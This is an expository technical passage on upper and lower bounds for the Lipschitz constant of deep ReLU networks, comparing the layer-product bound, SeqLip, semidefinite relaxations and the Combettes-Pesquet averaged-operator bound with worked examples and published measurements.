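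This calculation describes a typical input, but the Lipschitz constant is a maximum over all inputs, and the network might be much steeper at some of them. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) proves limits on how steep it can be for networks with d inputs, one output and H hidden layers of width n. The output weights have variance 1 and all other weights have variance 2/n. With one hidden layer, the constant is √d up to a fixed factor, with high probability.

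Their bounds for deeper networks are far apart. The lower bound is √d/4. It requires symmetric bias distributions and a width of at least a constant times dH². The upper bound allows any biases and any width above d + 2, but it is a constant times

(3√2)^H × √(d ln(en/(d + 1))).

The bound grows by a factor of 3√2 (about 4.24) per layer, faster than the layer product P. Apart from a factor of √H, a version for the expected value grows by 2√2 per layer, the same rate as P. These results therefore left open whether the true constant grows as fast as P.

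Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, settled the question for very wide networks with zero biases. The Lipschitz constant lies between two fixed multiples of

√(d ln(eH)),

with high probability. Going from 10 to 100 hidden layers raises the square root of ln(eH) from 1.82 to 2.37. At the same width it multiplies P by (2√2)^90, about 4 × 10^40. They also showed that the map from the input to the last hidden layer has a constant below a fixed number. For ten hidden layers the layer product for that map is about 16,384. This is half the figure for ten square layers, because the first matrix is now much taller than it is wide and has norm close to √2.

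The theorem requires the width to be at least a constant times dH⁶ ln(eH). For ten hidden layers, H⁶ ln(eH) is about 3.3 million, so unless the unstated constant is tiny, the network must be millions of times wider than its input. Practical networks are not nearly that wide. The heuristic calculation above suggests that the conclusion holds for much narrower networks, but the theorem does not cover them.

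The true constant's growth also depends on the biases. For biases from a fixed symmetric distribution with bounded density and tails that fall off at least exponentially, Dirksen and colleagues proved an upper bound of order √d (√H + √(ln n)), which still grows far more slowly than P. Without symmetry, the constant can grow exponentially. A large enough positive bias on every hidden neuron keeps them all active over some region of inputs, where the network is linear with a slope of about 2^(H/2) √d. Any upper bound that allows arbitrary biases, as Geuchen and colleagues' does, must therefore grow exponentially. This network's slope still grows by a factor of only 1.41 per layer, while P grows by a factor of 2.83. The remaining factor of 2 per layer comes from misalignment.

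The norm of W_m ... W_1 is the network's slope with every gate open, so it is a lower bound on K but not on the true constant L. In the identity network, for example, ‖W_2 W_1‖ = 2 but the true constant is 1. Zhou and Schoellig used this norm as a lower bound on L and concluded that L itself grows exponentially with depth once σ is at least 1/√n. At variance 2/n, the norm grows by a factor of √2 per layer, while the true constant of a wide zero-bias ReLU network grows only like √(ln(eH)).

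### Trained networks

Training changes the weights and the activation patterns together, so theorems about random weights do not apply to trained networks. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured both an upper bound on L in trained networks, the product of the layers' constants, and a lower bound, the largest Jacobian norm at any training input. The ratio of the two can overstate how loose the upper bound is, because L may be larger than the lower bound.

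They could nearly remove this uncertainty in one small case, a ReLU classifier trained on points from three classes in a two-dimensional square. The largest Jacobian norm at the training points was 135.8. Sampling a million points across the whole square raised it only to 144.2. The layer product was 389.1, about 2.7 times the densely sampled value.

For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, the upper bound was about 10^40 times the lower bound. Spread evenly over the 50 layers, this gap is a factor of 6.3 per layer. The upper bound was already about 10^27 before training.

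Khromov and Singh computed the lower bound from 200,000 images and used the smaller ResNet18 to check how much such a sample can miss. Random samples of that size gave values about 10.5% below the maximum over the full training set. Blending the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms raised the norms by less than a factor of 2. Undersampling of ordinary images therefore explains almost none of the gap of 40 orders of magnitude. Neither check covers inputs that look nothing like photographs, where the network could be much steeper. Besides multiplying weight norms, the ResNet50 bound adds 1 for each skip connection and includes the scaling in normalization layers.

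They studied depth directly with five fully connected networks with 64 neurons in each hidden layer. From two layers onwards, the upper bound grew roughly as depth to the power 3.33 and the lower bound as depth to the power 2.03, so the ratio of upper to lower bound grew by a factor of about 2.5 with each doubling of depth. Five shallow networks are too few to tell a power law from an exponential. Before training, the lower bound did not show this growth with depth, so part of the increase in P after training occurs because the network really is steeper.

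Training does not always widen the gap. In a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, the upper bound grew 66-fold during training and the lower bound 63-fold, so the ratio of upper to lower bound barely changed. With 65,536 neurons, the upper bound grew 10-fold and the lower bound 40-fold, so the ratio fell to a quarter of its initial value. Khromov and Singh describe the two bounds as drifting apart, which is true of their difference but not their ratio. We would expect the ratio to fall if training partly aligned the two layers, but Khromov and Singh did not test for alignment.

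Khromov and Singh's measurements of the gap seem to be the most recent for a large trained network. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) plots layer norms, their product and training accuracy for trained networks, including EfficientNet, an image classifier with extreme weight norms. It does not estimate the true constant, so its plots do not measure the gap.

### When the product is exact

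For two linear layers, ‖W_2 W_1‖ equals ‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖ if and only if W_1 sends some input that it stretches most to a direction that W_2 stretches most. With more layers, equality requires a single input that reaches every layer in a direction which that layer stretches most. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, describes the stronger condition in which all the singular vectors of adjacent layers match. The singular-vector matrices between adjacent layers then cancel, and every singular value of the whole network is a product of the layers' singular values.

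A ReLU network also needs an input that keeps the relevant neurons active. The chain of diag(2, 1) matrices in the previous section meets both conditions, since positive inputs keep every neuron active and every layer doubles the first coordinate. Similar networks exist for any choice of layer norms, so no valid bound that uses only those norms can be smaller than P. A tighter bound needs more information about the weights, such as their singular vectors.

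Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every vector, so all their singular values are 1. Misalignment therefore cannot occur, and a linear network with orthogonal matrices has P = L = 1. In a ReLU network, inactive neurons can still make L smaller than P. For example, a three-layer network could have zero biases and matrices I, −I and I, where I is the identity. The inputs to the second ReLU step are never positive, so the network's output is always zero, which gives L = 0 while P = 1. In a wide network with random orthogonal matrices and zero biases, each ReLU step shrinks a typical change by a factor of about √2, so ten steps shrink it by a factor of about 32.

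Normalization layers can make the true constant larger than the product of the weight norms. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) proves that, for some choice of orthogonal weights, the Lipschitz constant of a network with normalization grows exponentially with depth. The proof compares two sets of inputs that start exponentially close together and end a substantial distance apart. The product of the weight norms is 1 at every depth, so it is not an upper bound unless it also includes the constants of the normalization layers.

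Training can align the layers of a linear network. Gradient flow is an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For each pair of adjacent layers it keeps the matrix

W_(k+1)ᵀ W_(k+1) − W_k W_kᵀ

constant. If this difference is zero, the right singular vectors of W_(k+1) are the left singular vectors of W_k, and P is exact. If it is not zero, it becomes negligible once the weights are large. *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* (2018) uses this to prove that adjacent layers become more aligned as their norms grow. In a network with a single output, the layers also approach rank 1, and the ratio of P to the true constant approaches 1.

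*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* shows that gradient flow preserves a zero difference, but layers that start out aligned do not necessarily stay aligned. *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2020) studies networks with several outputs whose layers do stay aligned throughout training. In these networks, gradient descent changes only the singular values of the inner layers, never their singular vectors. This restricts what some networks can learn. For example, layers that must remain diagonal are always aligned, but they can only fit targets that a diagonal matrix can produce.

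These proofs do not extend directly to ReLU networks. With ReLUs and no biases, only the diagonal entries of the difference stay constant. That balances the incoming and outgoing weights of each neuron but does not make the singular vectors of adjacent layers match. The size of the gap in ResNet50 suggests that ordinary training leaves deep networks far from alignment.

### The law of robustness

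This gap also matters for a conjecture about memorization. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that a two-layer network with k neurons that fits N noisy data points must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(N/k). They proved a weaker version that replaces the true constant with an upper bound based on the spectral norm, which can be large even when the true constant is small. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved the conjecture for the true constant, up to a logarithmic factor, for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations.

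Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, extended the law to deeper networks. Suppose a network with p parameters of bounded size fits N data points with d coordinates more closely than the label noise should allow. For a broad class of data distributions, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(Nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. For a network with m layers, their general argument gives only the weaker lower bound √(Nd/(mp)).

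The depth m appears because the proof covers the set of possible networks with a finite grid. The grid must be finer when the output is more sensitive to the weights, and that sensitivity can grow exponentially with depth. Bubeck and Sellke bound this sensitivity using B, the product of the layer norms with every norm below 1 replaced by 1. This gives the stronger bound √(Nd/(p log B)), which barely depends on depth if B grows only polynomially. A deep network that attained the weaker bound containing m would therefore need a B exponentially larger than its true Lipschitz constant, and Bubeck and Sellke knew of no such network.

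An exponential gap alone is easy to produce. For example, the alternating network has B = 2^m and a Lipschitz constant of 1. But it does not fit noisy data, and setting every matrix to the identity gives the same function with B = 1, so the stronger bound applies to it. A tight example would need a gap that remains for every choice of weights that gives the same function in the same architecture.

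No one appears to have constructed a network that uses depth to violate the universal law of robustness. Peter (2026) reviews later work on the law in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* and mentions no such network. Bubeck and Sellke did build a three-layer network that violates the law, but it relies on parameters of unbounded size. For networks with bounded weights, *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) proves a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that falls exponentially with the number of layers. The bound implies that these networks need at least order log N layers to fit the data with a fixed Lipschitz constant, but it does not show that this many layers are enough.

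## How much is saved by following singular vectors from layer to layer?

SeqLip, a bound that Scaman and Virmaux proposed alongside AutoLip, removes part of the excess that misalignment adds to the layer-product bound P. It compares singular vectors only between neighbouring layers, so it does not account for effects across longer stretches of the network.

### Splitting the network at its activations

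Each weight matrix has a singular value decomposition W_i = U_i Σ_i V_iᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ_i holds the singular values and the columns of the orthogonal matrices U_i and V_i are the left and right singular vectors. If we substitute this into the free-gate product W_m D_(m−1) ... D_1 W_1, every inner Σ_i lies between two gate matrices. SeqLip splits each inner Σ_i into Σ_i^(1/2) × Σ_i^(1/2) and groups one factor with each neighbouring gate. Σ_1 and Σ_m have only one neighbouring gate each, so they are not split.

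Write S_i for Σ_i in the first and last layers and for Σ_i^(1/2) in all the others. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so

K ≤ max ‖S_m V_mᵀ D_(m−1) U_(m−1) S_(m−1)‖ × ... × max ‖S_2 V_2ᵀ D_1 U_1 S_1‖,

where each maximum runs over a single gate matrix. The right-hand side is SeqLip. Each factor is at most ‖S_(i+1)‖ ‖S_i‖, and these products multiply to P, so SeqLip always lies between K and P.

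With the split, the numbers of gate choices add instead of multiplying. Three hidden layers of 20 neurons require trying 3 × 2^20 combinations, about 3 million, instead of the 2^60 needed for K.

On the four-layer alternating network, where P = 16 and the true constant is 1, SeqLip gives 2. All the matrices are diagonal, and opening every gate gives the largest norms. The first factor is the norm of diag(√(1/2) × 2, √2 × 1/2), which is √2. The middle factor is the norm of the identity, which is 1, and the last is √2. Adding more pairs of layers only adds middle factors of 1, so SeqLip stays at 2 at every greater even depth, while P doubles with each layer.

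The remaining factor of 2 comes from the square roots. The first factor contains all of W_1 but only the square roots of W_2's singular values, which cancel W_1 only partly. If we instead give all of W_2's singular values to the first gate and all of W_3's to the last, the three factors are each 1 and the bound is exact. Pintore and Després point out that other factorizations give similar bounds. None of them is best for every network. For example, with the matrices I, diag(2, 1/2), diag(1/2, 2) and I, this alternative split gives a bound of 4, while the square roots give 2.

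A two-layer network has only one gate matrix, so SeqLip equals K. It therefore gives 2 on the two-layer identity network, whose true constant is 1. SeqLip cannot remove excess that comes from activation patterns no input produces.

### What the saving depends on

Consider the gate matrix D between two layers, and divide its SeqLip factor by ‖S_(i+1)‖ ‖S_i‖. The result is the share of P that survives at that activation. Let u be the first layer's leading left singular vector and v the second layer's leading right singular vector. Let r and r′ be the ratios of the second-largest to the largest singular value in the two layers. Finally, let c be the largest value of |vᵀDu| over all gates. Scaman and Virmaux's theorem is that the surviving share is at most

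√((1 − r − r′)c² + r + r′ + rr′).

To derive it, fix D and let a = |vᵀDu|. Separate the leading singular direction from all the others, on both the input and the output side. This cuts the matrix into four blocks:

- From leading direction to leading direction, the norm is a.
- From the leading input direction to the other outputs, it is at most √r′ √(1 − a²). The vector Du has length at most 1 and its component along v already has length a.
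- From the other inputs to the leading output direction, it is at most √r √(1 − a²), by the same argument.
- Between the remaining directions, it is at most √(rr′).

The norm of the whole matrix is at most the norm of the 2 × 2 matrix of these block norms, which is at most its Frobenius norm. The sum of the squares is

a² + (r + r′)(1 − a²) + rr′ = (1 − r − r′)a² + r + r′ + rr′.

If r + r′ is at most 1, this expression does not decrease as a grows, so replacing a by its maximum c gives the theorem. If r + r′ is greater than 1, this replacement is not justified, but the theorem still holds because the formula gives at least √(1 + rr′), which is at least 1, and the share can never exceed 1.

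The published proof contains an invalid step. It bounds the squared norm of the whole matrix by the squared norm of the first three blocks plus that of the fourth. This bound fails for the 2 × 2 matrix with every entry equal to 1/2, whose squared norm is 1, because the two parts add up to only about 0.90 (0.65 + 0.25). This matrix arises when one gate is open, the other is closed, and the singular vectors lie at 45 degrees to the axes. The argument with block norms reaches the same formula without that step.

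In the alternating network, every ratio is 1/4 and c is 0, so the theorem bounds each share by 3/4. Over three activations, that gives a bound of 16 × (3/4)³ = 6.75. The actual shares are 1/2, so SeqLip gives 2.

The surviving share is also at least c, because the norm of a matrix is at least the absolute value of any of its entries. SeqLip can therefore save a lot at an activation only if no choice of gates brings u close to v.

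### Random directions and the factor 1/π

If u and v are independent random directions in n dimensions, c tends to 1/π, about 0.318, as n grows. The quantity to maximize is the absolute value of

d_1 u_1 v_1 + d_2 u_2 v_2 + ... + d_n u_n v_n,

where the gates d_j lie between 0 and 1. The best choice is to open exactly the gates whose products u_j v_j are positive, or exactly those whose products are negative, whichever gives the larger sum.

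By symmetry, the two sums have the same limit. The vectors u and v can each be written as a vector of independent standard Gaussians divided by its length, which is close to √n. The positive sum is then close to the average positive part of XY, where X and Y are independent standard Gaussians. That average is half of E|X| × E|Y|. Each expectation is √(2/π), so the limit is 1/2 × 2/π = 1/π.

Closing the half of the gates whose terms cancel the others raises the overlap. In 1,000 dimensions, it rises to about ten times its typical value with every gate open.

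If the second singular values are negligible, SeqLip is about P/π^(m−1), or roughly P/97 for five layers. Scaman and Virmaux checked this on artificial networks with 100 neurons per layer and random singular vectors. Each matrix had one singular value of 1 and the rest equal to r. SeqLip followed the predicted decrease closely when r was small. The calculation concerns only SeqLip, and the true Lipschitz constant may be much smaller, although Luo and colleagues restate the result as an approximation of the constant itself.

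The second singular values are rarely negligible. With c = 1/π and r = r′ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees a share of 0.54 instead of 0.32, and once both ratios exceed 0.41, it guarantees no saving. The two largest singular values of a large square Gaussian matrix are almost equal, so the theorem guarantees no saving at the start of training for layers initialized this way.

The other assumption, that neighbouring layers have unrelated singular vectors, can become false during training. In *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, Lee (2026) trained 512 five-layer ReLU networks to add two numbers modulo 113, using hidden layers of 256 neurons and the AdamW optimizer with weight decay. For the pairs of neighbours among layers 2 to 5, Lee measured |vᵀu|, which is about 0.05 for unrelated directions. The average over the pairs rose steeply up to step 30,000 and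 stayed close to 1 from step 50,000 onwards. Since c is at least |vᵀu|, SeqLip can save almost nothing on average at these activations.

In a second set of 512 networks, trained with a noisier optimizer, neighbouring layers lined up only partly, and layers 2 and 3 did not. Lee's explanation for this optimizer starts from the difference between W_(i+1)ᵀW_(i+1) and W_i W_iᵀ, with the biases included in W_i. Weight decay shrinks this difference at every step, but pairs of neurons that switch on for different training examples can restore it. Neighbouring layers therefore line up where the neurons in their strongest patterns switch on and off together.

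Larger networks seem to behave differently. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tracked neighbouring layers in several larger models, including an LSTM and a Transformer. Their leading singular vectors became weakly aligned shortly after training began, and the alignment then became more diffuse. SeqLip can improve on P by more in such networks, provided that the largest singular values are well above the rest.

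### The 2018 experiments

Scaman and Virmaux tested SeqLip on trained perceptrons, on convolutional networks trained to classify the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and on AlexNet, an early large image classifier. The perceptrons had 20 neurons per layer and learned a smooth random function of two variables from 15,000 points. The lower bounds in the table come from a grid search over the two inputs for the perceptrons and from simulated annealing, a randomized search, for the digit classifiers.

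| Network | P | SeqLip | P divided by SeqLip | Lower bound on L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 4 layers | 33.0 | 21.5 | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Perceptron, 5 layers | 134 | 72.9 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| Perceptron, 7 layers | 295 | 130 | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| Perceptron, 10 layers | 19,248 | 2,463 | 7.8 | 17.1 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 174 | 86 | 2.0 | 25.5 |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 790 | 335 | 2.4 | 22.2 |
| MNIST, 7 layers | 12,141 | 3,629 | 3.3 | 43.6 |
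| MNIST, 10 layers | 4.5 × 10^6 | 8.2 × 10^5 | 5.5 | 107.8 |
| AlexNet | 3.62 × 10^7 | 5.45 × 10^6 | 6.6 | none |

The perceptrons give the clearest comparison, because a grid search in two dimensions comes close to the true constant. For the 10-layer perceptron, P is about 1,130 times the grid value and SeqLip is 144 times it. SeqLip is therefore smaller than P by a factor of 7.8, which is a factor of 1.26 for each of the nine activations, far below π. SeqLip's excess over the true constant still grows exponentially with depth, but more slowly than P's.

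The lower bounds for the digit classifiers are less reliable. On the 10-layer perceptron, simulated annealing found a slope of only 5.8, while the grid search found 17.1, so some of the apparent gap for the convolutional networks may come from a poor search.

One reviewer of Scaman and Virmaux's conference submission thought a gain of about one order of magnitude was modest, since P probably overestimates the constant by much more. Another worried about how much computation the decompositions would take for wide layers and thought the AlexNet value was still too large.

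*Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) later ran SeqLip and got 72,000 for a small MNIST network, 7,000 for a CIFAR-10 network and 174 million for AlexNet. SeqLip had produced no result for VGG-16 after 48 hours. The AlexNet value is 32 times the 2018 one, possibly because the trained weights differed. Scaman and Virmaux gave that reason when their own AlexNet figure disagreed with an earlier one.

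### Why the figures for large networks are estimates

Trying every gate combination is feasible for layers of about 20 neurons. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux used Greedy SeqLip, which searches for each maximum by gradient ascent on the gates. Every value the search visits is at most the true maximum, so Greedy SeqLip approaches SeqLip from below, as power iteration does with a norm.

The ascent's result can fall below the Lipschitz constant. For example, the function ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(−x) has slope 1 for positive x and −2 for negative x, so L = 2. With free gates, the slope is d_1 − 2d_2. If the ascent starts with the first gate open and the second closed, the absolute slope is 1. Closing the first gate a little or opening the second a little reduces it, so the search stops and returns 1.

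Such failures may be uncommon. Where Scaman and Virmaux could compute the exact maximum, the greedy search came within 1% of it. For the 10-layer perceptron, the search gave 2,463.36 and the exact maximum was 2,463.44. But they could compute the exact maximum only for narrow layers, so these results are weak evidence about layers with thousands of neurons.

For the convolutional networks and AlexNet, they also kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. Dropping the others removes rows and columns from the matrix inside each maximum, which cannot increase its norm. This second approximation can therefore also make the estimate too low, but not too high.

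Adding back a bound on the missing part could repair the truncation. Between two inner layers, the missing part adds at most √q + √q′ to the surviving share, where q and q′ are the ratios of the 201st singular value to the largest in the two layers. Because of the square roots, this correction is large even when the ratios are small. If both ratios are 1%, it adds 0.2, so a share of 0.3 becomes 0.5.

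### Certified bounds on each gate maximum

Turning SeqLip into a certificate for wide layers requires an upper bound on each gate maximum. The simplest case is a two-layer network with one output. Its gradient is d_1 a_1 + ... + d_n a_n, where d_j is the j-th gate and a_j is the j-th row of W_1 multiplied by the j-th output weight. As the gates vary between 0 and 1, these sums fill a zonotope, a polytope made by adding line segments together.

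*Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) describes a bound for general zonotopes that is quick to compute. It encloses the zonotope in the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes and uses the largest norm in the box. For example, let W_1 have rows (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0), and let the output be the sum of the two ReLUs. The gradient is (d_1 − d_2, d_2, d_1). Its length is √2, about 1.41, when each gate is fully open or fully closed and at least one is open, so K = 1.41. The layer product is √3 × √2 = 2.45. The gradient's coordinates lie in [−1, 1], [0, 1] and [0, 1], so the box gives √3 = 1.73.

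Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, use a semidefinite relaxation, which is usually tighter. They replace each gate by a sign t_j = 2d_j − 1 and introduce one extra sign t_0. In the example, the squared length of the gradient becomes

¼ [(t_1 − t_2)² + (t_2 + t_0)² + (t_1 + t_0)²].

With signs, at most two of the three squares can be nonzero, and each of those equals 4, so the maximum is 2. The relaxation lets each t_j be a unit vector instead of a sign. If t_1, t_2 and −t_0 point 120 degrees apart in a plane, each square is 3 and the total is 9/4. The bound is the square root of this total, 1.5, which is about 6% above K. The relaxation can never give a bound below K, because it still allows the original signs.

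For Euclidean length and one output, a 1998 theorem by Yurii Nesterov implies that the bound from this relaxation is at most √(π/2) (about 1.25) times K. Wang and colleagues note that, for the closely related matrix-norm problem, guaranteeing a better factor is NP-hard.

Their experiments measured input changes by the largest change in any coordinate, for which the guaranteed factor is 1.783. On two-layer MNIST networks with 8 and 16 hidden neurons, where they could try every gate pattern, the relaxation was 5.5% and 5.7% too high. With 256 hidden neurons, the relaxation gave 425 and the layer product gave 2,697, while the largest gradient norm at 200,000 sampled inputs was 307. Computing the relaxation for this network took 71 seconds per class. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had used essentially the same relaxation in 2018 without proving how close it comes.

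A solver that stops this maximization early can still return a number that is too low. The dual form of the relaxation avoids the problem. Write a SeqLip factor as the maximum of ‖BDC‖ over gates, where B = S_(i+1)V_(i+1)ᵀ and C = U_i S_i. For an input x, let z = DCx. Each z_j lies between 0 and (Cx)_j, so z_j((Cx)_j − z_j) is never negative. Now suppose we find a number ζ and nonnegative multipliers λ_j such that

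ζ‖x‖² − ‖Bz‖² − 2 Σ_j λ_j z_j((Cx)_j − z_j) ≥ 0

for all vectors x and z. Then ‖BDCx‖² ≤ ζ‖x‖² for every choice of gates, so √ζ is an upper bound on the factor.

Any multipliers that satisfy the inequality give a valid bound, and checking them only requires showing that a symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues. In the example above, λ_1 = λ_2 = 3/2 works with ζ = 2.25 and again gives a bound of 1.5. Wang and colleagues proved that for two-layer networks with one output, their relaxation is the dual of LipSDP, a semidefinite method that also covers deeper networks.

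The argument from the inequality does not depend on the number of outputs, so it applies to every SeqLip factor. Multiplying the resulting bounds gives a certified bound for the whole network. This bound never exceeds P, because setting every multiplier to ‖B‖² always gives √ζ = ‖B‖ ‖C‖.

The looser each relaxation is, the less of SeqLip's saving remains. On the 10-layer perceptron, SeqLip saves a factor of 7.8. If relaxation loosened the bound by a factor of 1.25 at each of the nine activations, the total loss would be a factor of 7.6, almost the entire saving. If it loosened the bound by 5.5% at each, the total loss would be a factor of only 1.6. These figures are only a rough guide to inner layers, because the first uses a guarantee for one output and the second uses measurements in another norm.

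*MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) keeps the gates at 0 or 1 and formulates the maximum as a mixed-integer quadratic program. Branch-and-bound solvers maintain an upper bound throughout the search, so stopping early still gives a valid bound, though it may be loose.

The semidefinite approach can also treat several layers at once. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* tests this on its small MNIST network by bounding each sequence of affine and ReLU steps with a semidefinite program, then combining the results with a bound for the pooling layers. The resulting bound was 67,000, slightly below SeqLip's 72,000, but the method ran out of memory on the larger networks.

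## What is gained by bounding several layers together?

The norm of a product of matrices is often much smaller than the product of their norms. The layer-product bound P multiplies the norms separately because an activation sits between consecutive weight matrices. But a ReLU is partly linear, since ReLU(x) = ½x + ½|x|, and the linear term lets neighbouring matrices multiply directly. Combettes and Pesquet (2019) used this in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* to derive a bound that lies between P and the free-gate maximum K.

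### Averaged operators

An activation R is a-averaged if

R = (1 − a) Id + aQ,

where Id is the identity map, a is between 0 and 1, and Q is some map with Lipschitz constant at most 1. For a function of one variable, this means that every slope lies between 1 − 2a and 1. The smallest possible a is therefore half the distance from 1 down to the lowest slope.

Syed and Hu point out that P does not account for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never having a negative slope. The constant a includes this information.

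| Activation | Range of slopes | a |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Leaky ReLU, with slope s for negative inputs | s to 1 | (1 − s)/2 |
| tanh | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Swish, multiplied by 10/11 | −0.09 to 1 | about 0.55 |
| Absolute value | −1 to 1 | 1 |

Swish is x times the sigmoid of x. Its steepest slope is about 1.1, so Combettes and Pesquet scale it down to make it 1-Lipschitz.

### Deriving the bound

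Pintore and Després give a short derivation for gates between 0 and 1. Write each gate matrix as D_i = ½(I + Z_i). The matrix Z_i = 2D_i − I is diagonal with entries between −1 and 1, so its norm is at most 1. For three layers, expanding the product gives

W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1 = ¼ (W_3 W_2 W_1 + W_3 W_2 Z_1 W_1 + W_3 Z_2 W_2 W_1 + W_3 Z_2 W_2 Z_1 W_1).

The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. Splitting each term at its Z matrices, which have norm at most 1, then gives the three-layer bound

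A_3 = ¼ (‖W_1‖ ‖W_2‖ ‖W_3‖ + ‖W_1‖ ‖W_3 W_2‖ + ‖W_2 W_1‖ ‖W_3‖ + ‖W_3 W_2 W_1‖).

Each term corresponds to one way of cutting the chain of matrices into blocks. The identity joins two neighbouring matrices, and Z cuts between them. With m layers there are m − 1 places to cut, so there are 2^(m−1) ways to cut the chain. The Combettes-Pesquet bound, A_m, multiplies the block norms for each way of cutting and averages the results.

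For other values of a, the bound is the expected product of the block norms when the network is cut at each activation independently with probability a. If a = 0, there are no cuts, and the bound is ‖W_m ... W_1‖, the norm of the network without its activations. If a = 1, every activation is a cut, and the bound is P. Absolute-value activations have a = 1, so a network that uses them gains nothing from this method, even if its layers are badly misaligned.

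Extra cuts can only increase a product of block norms, so the bound never decreases as a grows. For activations that act on each coordinate separately,

‖W_m ... W_1‖ ≤ K ≤ A_m ≤ P.

As the identity network shows, the true constant L can be smaller than every quantity in this chain.

The original proof substitutes (1 − a) Id + aQ for each activation and applies the triangle inequality to the difference between two outputs. Because it does not use gates or derivatives, it also covers averaged activations that mix coordinates.

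### A recursion with fewer norms

The number of terms doubles with each layer, but many of them share the same blocks. Combettes and Pesquet group the terms by the position of the last cut. For ReLU this gives A_1 = ‖W_1‖ and

A_k = ‖W_k ... W_1‖ / 2^(k−1) + Σ ‖W_k ... W_(i+1)‖ A_i / 2^(k−i),

where the sum runs over i from 1 to k − 1. The first term has no cuts. In the others the last cut comes just after layer i, and A_i already accounts for every way of cutting the layers before it.

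The recursion needs one norm for each run of consecutive layers, which is m(m + 1)/2 norms for m layers. For 20 layers, that is 210 norms instead of 524,288 terms.

As with P, the result is a proven bound only if none of the computed norms is below its true value. Gram iteration ensures this, but for dense layers it requires multiplying out each block.

### The alternating network

In the two-layer alternating network, W_2 W_1 is the identity and each matrix has norm 2. The bound is therefore ½(1 + 4) = 2.5, compared with P = 4 and a true constant of 1.

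With four layers, a block has norm 2 if it contains an odd number of matrices and norm 1 if it contains an even number. The recursion gives A_1 = 2, A_2 = 2.5 and A_3 = 3.5, and then

A_4 = 1/8 + (2 × 2)/8 + (1 × 2.5)/4 + (2 × 3.5)/2 = 4.75.

P is 16 at this depth. On this network the recursion simplifies to A_k = A_(k−1) + ½A_(k−2), so the bound grows by a factor of about 1.37 per layer and reaches about 699 at 20 layers. That is 1,500 times smaller than P at that depth, but the true constant is still 1 and SeqLip gives 2.

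SeqLip is not always the tighter of the two, because it compares only neighbouring layers. Take the three matrices diag(2, 1/2), I and diag(1/2, 2). The outer matrices cancel each other, but SeqLip does not compare them because the identity is between them, so it gives 4, the same as P. The Combettes-Pesquet bound gives ¼(1 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 3.25.

### At most a factor of two per activation

One way of cutting the chain is to cut it everywhere, which contributes P/2^(m−1) to the average. No other term is negative, so for ReLU

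A_m ≥ P/2^(m−1).

The method can therefore save at most a factor of 2 per activation. Pintore and Després correctly say that the small weight on P drastically reduces P's influence in deep networks, but if P grows by more than a factor of 2 per layer, A_m must still grow exponentially.

They give an example of this. A known construction approximates x² between 0 and 1 by composing a tent-shaped function with itself, and each composition adds a ReLU layer. With six hidden layers, the network's true constant is 1.98, P is 2,049 and the Combettes-Pesquet bound is 66.0. Adding the sixth hidden layer multiplies P by 4.0 but the Combettes-Pesquet bound by only 2.1, so the method tightens the bound almost as much as it can at that step.

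Random networks save less. For wide square layers with He initialization, P grows by a factor of about 2.83 per layer. Random matrix theory gives the norm of a product of j such matrices as about

2^(j/2) × √((j + 1)^(j+1) / j^j).

For two matrices this is 5.2, compared with 8 for the product of their norms. With these values, the recursion gives a bound that grows by a factor of about 2.30 per layer. For ten layers the bound is about 5,100, compared with 32,768 for P. This is a reduction by a factor of 6.4, although nine activations would allow a reduction by a factor of up to 512.

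Combettes and Pesquet tested much smaller networks, with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 neurons, and 3 outputs. They drew 1,000 sets of weights from the standard normal distribution and divided each quantity by P.

| Quantity divided by P | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Combettes-Pesquet bound | 0.670 | 0.511 |
| Free-gate maximum K | 0.453 | 0.242 |
| Norm of W_3 W_2 W_1 | 0.375 | 0.121 |

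With three layers, the first ratio is always at least 0.25. On average, the bound is a third smaller than P, while the exact value of K is less than half of P.

Pintore and Després repeated the test in the ∞-norm, which measures a vector by its largest coordinate. The average ratio was 0.454 for the Combettes-Pesquet bound, 0.326 for their version of SeqLip and 0.142 for K. SeqLip was better on average than the Combettes-Pesquet bound but less consistent, with a worst ratio of 0.679 compared with 0.579.

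### Networks with positive weights

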